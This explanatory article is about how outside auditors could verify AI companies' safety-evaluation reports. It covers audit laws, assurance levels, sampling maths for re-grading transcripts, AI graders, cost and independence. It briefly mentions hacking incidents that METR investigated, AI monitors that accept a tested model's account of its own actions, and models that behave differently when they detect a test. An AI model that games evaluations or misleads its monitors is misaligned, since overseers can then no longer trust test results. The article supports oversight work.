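METR has since published other work on Anthropic, but on different questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own August report and was written under older terms that let the company veto publication. A longer METR report, published on 5 November, examined how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was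 separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents.

As of late November 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings on the four incidents. Its access would let it compare Anthropic's list of runs with other records and test the screen with planted cases.

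## AI safety-evaluation reports: what an auditor would sample

AI companies make most of their safety claims in safety-evaluation reports, which describe how they tested a model for dangerous abilities or conduct and what they found. These reports are more routine than METR's investigation at Anthropic, which concerns a few runs that went wrong. A developer might report, for example, that a model gave harmful help in 2% of test runs, a figure that can be based on thousands of transcripts. From 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to hire outside auditors.

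### What the laws require

Illinois's SB 315 was the only US AI law requiring third-party audits when the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reviewed it in July. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places this duty on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

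Each year the auditor checks whether the developer complied with these duties, which include a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit therefore covers evaluation results, and an auditor can hardly judge whether a published result is misleading without looking at the evidence. But the Act doesn't specify how much evidence to examine. The auditor has to report whether the developer substantially complied, describe material deviations and assess internal controls. An auditor could perhaps do this from policies and staff interviews, without reading any transcripts.

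The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act doesn't mention sampling, but it requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants' standards include rules on sampling, so an auditor who extrapolated from hand-picked transcripts would arguably breach this requirement.

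California's SB 53 has nearly the same disclosure rules and the same ban on false statements, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), but it does not require an audit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that, without outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

California added two laws on auditors in September 2026. Under one of them, SB 813, a state agency will designate independent verification organisations, but the law explicitly does not require developers to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must describe their metrics and methods, which would be a natural place to explain their sampling.

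AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029 if they check the controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives them no right of access, but they must report any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. This reporting rule is useful because it lets readers distinguish a clean result from one based on very little evidence.

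Judging by its headings, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has sections on transparency and reporting but none on audits. An amendment brought the act closer to California's law, including by setting the same $500 million threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Developers that sign it report their evaluation results to the EU's AI Office, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office can ask for more. Five samples show a reader what a test looked like, but they are too few to estimate precisely how often the grading is wrong. Even if all five are graded correctly,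 the error rate could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence.

The code also has developers bring in independent evaluators to test the model. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists two exemptions, one for a model similarly safe to one that already complies and one for a developer unable to appoint a qualified evaluator. The evaluators' new results are valuable, but they don't show whether the developer reported its own results correctly.

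| Rule | Evaluation results | Auditor's access | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | developer summarises them, and the yearly audit covers that duty | all materials reasonably necessary | no rule, but audits must follow accepted standards |
| California SB 53 | developer summarises them | no audit | no rule |
| California SB 813 | no required audit; the law sets criteria for auditors | no right of access | no rule |
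| California AB 1405 | audits of controls, processes or systems | no right of access, but auditors must report gaps | no rule |
| New York RAISE Act | transparency duties similar to California's | no audit | no audit to which a rule could apply |
| EU code | developer reports them, and outside evaluators test the model | access for testing the model | at least five random samples per evaluation |

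### How much an audit can assure

Two audits of the same report can support very different conclusions, depending on what the auditors saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers this difference.

At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, they would take fewer assumptions for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible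 yet.

An AAL-1 audit of a safety-evaluation report could establish that a published number matches the transcripts the company handed over. To conclude that the company handed over all the relevant transcripts, the auditor needs to compare them with other internal records, which is closer to AAL-2. A company that falsified both the transcripts and the other records could still deceive this auditor, so only AAL-4 would justify a claim that no serious deception took place.

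Developers also describe outside assessments themselves. The Illinois and California laws require the largest developers to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but a summary may not show what the evaluators examined. "An outside group tested the model for two weeks" could mean that the group typed prompts into a finished product or that it read the developer's own transcripts. Brundage and colleagues note that the contracts for this work are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence its timing, scope and publication. OpenAI, for example, set the dates its outside investigators could examine, while Anthropic later gave six METR employees access to its internal systems. Anthropic's arrangement looks closer to AAL-2, although neither company has to label its audits this way.

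### From the report to the logs and back

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's report makes four claims about a new model:

- The model gave harmful help in 240 of 12,000 test runs, or 2.0%.
- This is below the company's own limit of 3% for release.
- The company tested the same version that it released.
- An outside firm found no serious problems.

The auditor begins with a list like this because different claims require different evidence. Transcripts can support the 2.0% figure, but the auditor has to check the model version against the company's release records and should get the outside firm's findings directly from that firm. Illinois requires developers to publish their summaries in machine-readable form, which should make the list easier to compile.

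Next, the auditor recalculates the reported figures from the logs to catch arithmetic mistakes, then checks that the report includes every logged run. If the logs contained 12,900 runs and the developer had excluded 900 as technical failures, the auditor would want to read those 900. If 90 of them were harmful, the overall rate would be 330 out of 12,900, or 2.6%. An exclusion may be reasonable, especially if the developer set the exclusion rule before seeing any results. In the rest of this section, the 12,000 runs are the full set.

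### Tests that never reached the report

A developer can also report one evaluation accurately and omit others. Suppose it runs a test of 500 cases five times, and the model's true rate of harmful help is 3% each time. By chance, the lowest of the five results will be about 2.1% on average. Publishing only that result would understate the risk by almost a third, even if every transcript behind it were graded correctly.

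A completeness test checks whether the report omits any evaluations. The auditor would start from records that exist for other reasons, such as the list of jobs on the company's computers, bills for computing time or invoices from firms that write test questions, because sampling the published tests can't reveal an omission. For each evaluation in those records, the auditor looks for a published result or a documented reason for leaving it out. The Illinois access rule probably covers such records, but a developer could argue that they aren't reasonably necessary.

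A random sample of the computer jobs could easily miss a single unfavourable evaluation, so it would be better to group the jobs by evaluation and account for every group.

### Re-grading the transcripts

As with the hospital company's ledger, the auditor checks every result that decided the release and samples the rest. The auditor reads all 240 transcripts that the developer graded harmful and any borderline cases that its staff discussed before the release. The other 11,760 transcripts, graded harmless, deserve more suspicion because the developer benefits when a harmful transcript is graded harmless.

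The company's 3% limit allows 360 harmful runs in total. Since 240 are already known, the limit holds only if at most 120 of the other 11,760 transcripts, or 1.02%, are misgraded. By the formula for a clean sample, finding no grading errors in 293 randomly chosen transcripts would rule out a higher rate at 95% confidence. The auditor rounds this up to 300, gets a fixed copy of the list, and only then draws the random numbers.

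The auditor confirms all 240 harmful grades but finds that three of the 300 "harmless" transcripts are harmful. Three errors in 300 give a best estimate of 1.0% and an upper limit of 2.6%. Projecting these rates to the 11,760 transcripts and adding the 240 gives:

| | Harmful runs graded harmless | All harmful runs | Rate in 12,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's report | 0 | 240 | 2.0% |
| Best estimate | 118 | 358 | 3.0% |
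| Upper limit at 95% confidence | about 302 | about 542 | 4.5% |

The reported rate of 2.0% is too low, since the true rate is at least 2.3% with 95% confidence. The auditor can't confirm that the true rate is below the company's 3% limit, because the best estimate is 2.98% and the sample is compatible with rates well above 3%. Sequential tests would let the auditor continue sampling, but if the true rate is this close to the limit, the auditor would probably have to re-grade nearly all of the transcripts to settle the question.

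A single judgement matters a great deal when the count is this small. If the developer persuades the auditor that one of the three transcripts was harmless, the best estimate falls from 3.0% to 2.7%. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. One way is to let the developer send written arguments to someone who grades the disputed transcripts without knowing either side's grades.

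The auditor's graders can be wrong too. If they mistake one harmless transcript in a hundred for a harmful one, they will report about three errors in a sample of 300 even if the developer graded everything correctly. At least two people should therefore grade each apparent error independently. Graders may also miss harm. If they notice only 80% of harmful transcripts, the best estimate becomes 3.2%, which is over the company's limit.

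The auditor can measure this by mixing some of the 240 confirmed cases into the sample with their grades hidden. Those cases may be easier to spot than the ones the developer's grader missed.

The auditor could then report that, under the report's definition of harm, the developer understated the rate of harmful help in these 12,000 runs. The best estimate is 3.0%, and the rate is at most 4.5% at 95% confidence. The developer may not have broken the law, because Illinois exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption might cover an unintentional understatement caused by errors in a reasonable grading system.

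### Several transcripts from the same task

Developers often run a model many times on the same task because its answers vary. Suppose the 12,000 transcripts come from 600 tasks with 20 runs each. If the auditor draws 300 transcripts at random from the whole list, the limits above hold even if the misgraded ones cluster in a few tasks, just as the mortgage lender's limits held despite its one careless branch.

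A grader has to understand a task before judging what the model did, and learning 300 tasks takes a long time. Choosing 30 tasks at random and reading ten transcripts from each is faster, but ten transcripts from one task give the auditor less information than ten from different tasks. If the developer's grader misunderstood a task, it may have misgraded most of that task's runs.

The within-task correlation measures how alike the transcripts of one task are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than transcripts of different tasks and 1 if they are all right or all wrong together. Take a correlation of 0.3, and let v be the variance of a single grade, counted as 1 for misgraded and 0 for correct. Each of the 300 transcripts contributes v to the variance of the total number of errors. It also contributes 0.3 × v for each of the nine other sampled transcripts from its task. The variance of the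 total is

300 × v × (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 300 × v × 3.7

If the transcripts were independent, the variance would be 300 × v, so the actual variance is 3.7 times as large. The sample is therefore about as informative as 81 independent transcripts (300 / 3.7). Statisticians call 3.7 the design effect and 81 the effective sample size.

| Tasks chosen | Transcripts per task | Design effect | Effective sample size |
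|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1.0 | 300 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.3 | 231 |
| 60 | 5 | 2.2 | 136 |
| 30 | 10 | 3.7 | 81 |
| 10 | 30 | 9.7 | 31 |

The last row would need tasks with at least 30 runs. Reading more transcripts from the same 30 tasks hardly helps. If the auditor read all 20 runs of each task, the 600 transcripts would give an effective sample of only 90.

If three of the 300 transcripts from 30 tasks turned out to be misgraded, the best estimate would still be about 3.0%, but the upper limit would rise from 4.5% to a little over 7%. This is only an approximation, because errors are rare and the correlation is uncertain. The auditor can estimate the correlation from the sample, but three errors are far too few to do it well. Reading one or two transcripts from each of many tasks is safer, if possible.

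The same problem affects readers who want to know how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind. If harmful outcomes also have a within-task correlation of 0.3, the 12,000 runs give about as much information as 1,800 independent ones. The margin of error around a rate of 2.0% is then about 0.65 percentage points, compared with 0.25 for 12,000 independent runs.

### AI models as second graders

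An AI model could re-grade all 11,760 transcripts quickly. But investigators at OpenAI and Anthropic found that AI readers can too readily accept a tested model's account of its own actions, so the auditor shouldn't rely on the count without checking it.

An auditor can still use an unreliable AI grader if people check both the transcripts it flags and a random sample of those it doesn't. For example, if it flags 200 of the 11,760 transcripts, people might read all 200 and find that 90 are harmful, then read a random 300 of the 11,560 unflagged transcripts and find no harmful ones. Together with the 240 harmful runs already known, that makes 330 out of 12,000. At 95% confidence, at most about 115 more remain among the unflagged transcripts, so the rate is between 2.75% and about 3.7%.

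This takes 500 human readings instead of 300, but it lowers the upper limit from 4.5% to 3.7% and finds 90 actual cases for the developer to study. The upper limit doesn't depend on the AI grader being accurate, because people draw and read the random sample. A poor grader would leave more harmful transcripts unflagged, and they would tend to turn up in that sample.

The AI grader should preferably come from a different company than the grader the developer used. Two versions of one model may overlook the same kinds of harm, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the grades are right. The auditor can also have the AI grader assess a second copy of each transcript with the tested model's written reasoning removed, as Anthropic did with its monitor.

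The AI model can also help choose new tests based on earlier answers, the approach that Zhou and colleagues studied. This differs from verifying a report, because discovering a new failure shows that the developer's tests were incomplete, not that the developer misreported the tests it ran.

### What the logs cannot show

If every step goes well, the auditor can conclude that the report accurately describes the tests. Sampling more transcripts would not show whether those tests predict what the model will do once people use it.

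The tasks in a safety evaluation are usually written for the test rather than randomly sampled from real requests, so they may miss some harmful uses. For example, a model may refuse a crude request for help with a weapon but comply when a user splits it into innocent-looking parts. The auditor can compare the test tasks with records of real use if the company allows it, but a new model has no such records. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

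Even a realistic test measures the rate per attempt, while an attacker can try repeatedly. At a harmful-help rate of 2%, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. At 3%, the chance is 78%. The real chance could be lower if the attempts are not independent, or higher if the attacker learns from each refusal. Correcting the rate from 2% to 3% matters for the report's honesty, but either rate could be unacceptable if the request is dangerous enough.

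Sampling can also miss very rare harms. If all 12,000 runs had been independent and harmless, the upper limit on the harm rate would be 0.025%. At that rate, a model that answers ten million similar requests a day could still give 2,500 harmful answers.

Developers also adjust the model and the software around it after the test, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. For the constructed report, the auditor could name the exact model version and the safeguards that were active. Otherwise, a yearly audit would have the same weakness as the September test of controls for an opinion on 31 December.

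Brundage and colleagues also think auditors should be able to set their own measures, not just validate those a company has chosen. This would add evidence that isn't in the logs. It would also make the auditor responsible for a judgement about the model's safety, which is much harder to defend than a count of misgraded transcripts.

### Cost

Suppose a grader needs 20 minutes per transcript and two people grade each one. The 540 transcripts in the example would take 360 hours, compared with 8,000 hours for all 12,000. A report with 50 evaluations of this size would still take 18,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's work. If the auditor does the full procedure only for the five evaluations that decided the release, the total is 1,800 hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, that costs $360,000, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that Illinois requires to hire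 an auditor.

The calculation is too optimistic for agent runs as long as those in the OpenAI investigation. For such runs, auditors have to rely on AI readers for most of the work, check passages by hand and accept a less certain conclusion.

Finding qualified auditors may be harder than paying them. Brundage and colleagues rank expanding the audit profession quickly without losing quality among the most urgent challenges. A badly understaffed audit might be worse than none if readers take the auditor's signature as proof.

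### Secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some transcripts private. A transcript in which a model explains how to make a pathogen is dangerous, and test questions stop being useful if future models can learn them. Random sampling limits disclosure because the auditor needs to read only a few hundred transcripts and can do so on the company's premises. Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting AI models summarise material that is too sensitive to share.

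Secrecy is more damaging when it covers the audit method. In Illinois, the auditor's report must describe the methodology and the information reviewed, and the developer must publish a copy within 30 days. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must explain the redactions as far as secrecy permits. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. If a developer redacted the sample size or the number of errors, outsiders could not judge the auditor's conclusion, though those two numbers seem unlikely to reveal a legitimate secret.

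Limits on copying could also prevent a later check of the audit. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for ten years, but Illinois lets developers forbid auditors from taking documentation away. An auditor could keep the random seed, the transcript numbers and a hash of each file, and leave the files with the developer. Another auditor could then draw the same sample and confirm that nobody had altered the files.

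### Independence

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, much as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

AB 1405 adds some protection against conflicts of interest. Auditors may not review their own work, and a former employee of the developer has to wait 12 months before auditing anything they had material responsibility for. Earlier versions of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

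Brundage and colleagues call for longer-lasting safeguards, including waiting periods for staff moving in either direction between auditors and the companies they audit, and payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on those companies. They also propose a body modelled on the PCAOB that would inspect auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Assigning auditors at random might be difficult while few organisations can do the work, but a second auditor could re-grade a random 30 of the 300 sampled transcripts. This would at least discourage careless or invented grading, at a tenth of the cost of re-grading all 300.

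Federal rules could change this. DLA Piper reports that independent audits are also under consideration in a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Illinois will let developers follow a designated federal law instead of its own, but only if the federal law requires audits of their catastrophic-risk assessments and incident reporting that are at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires.
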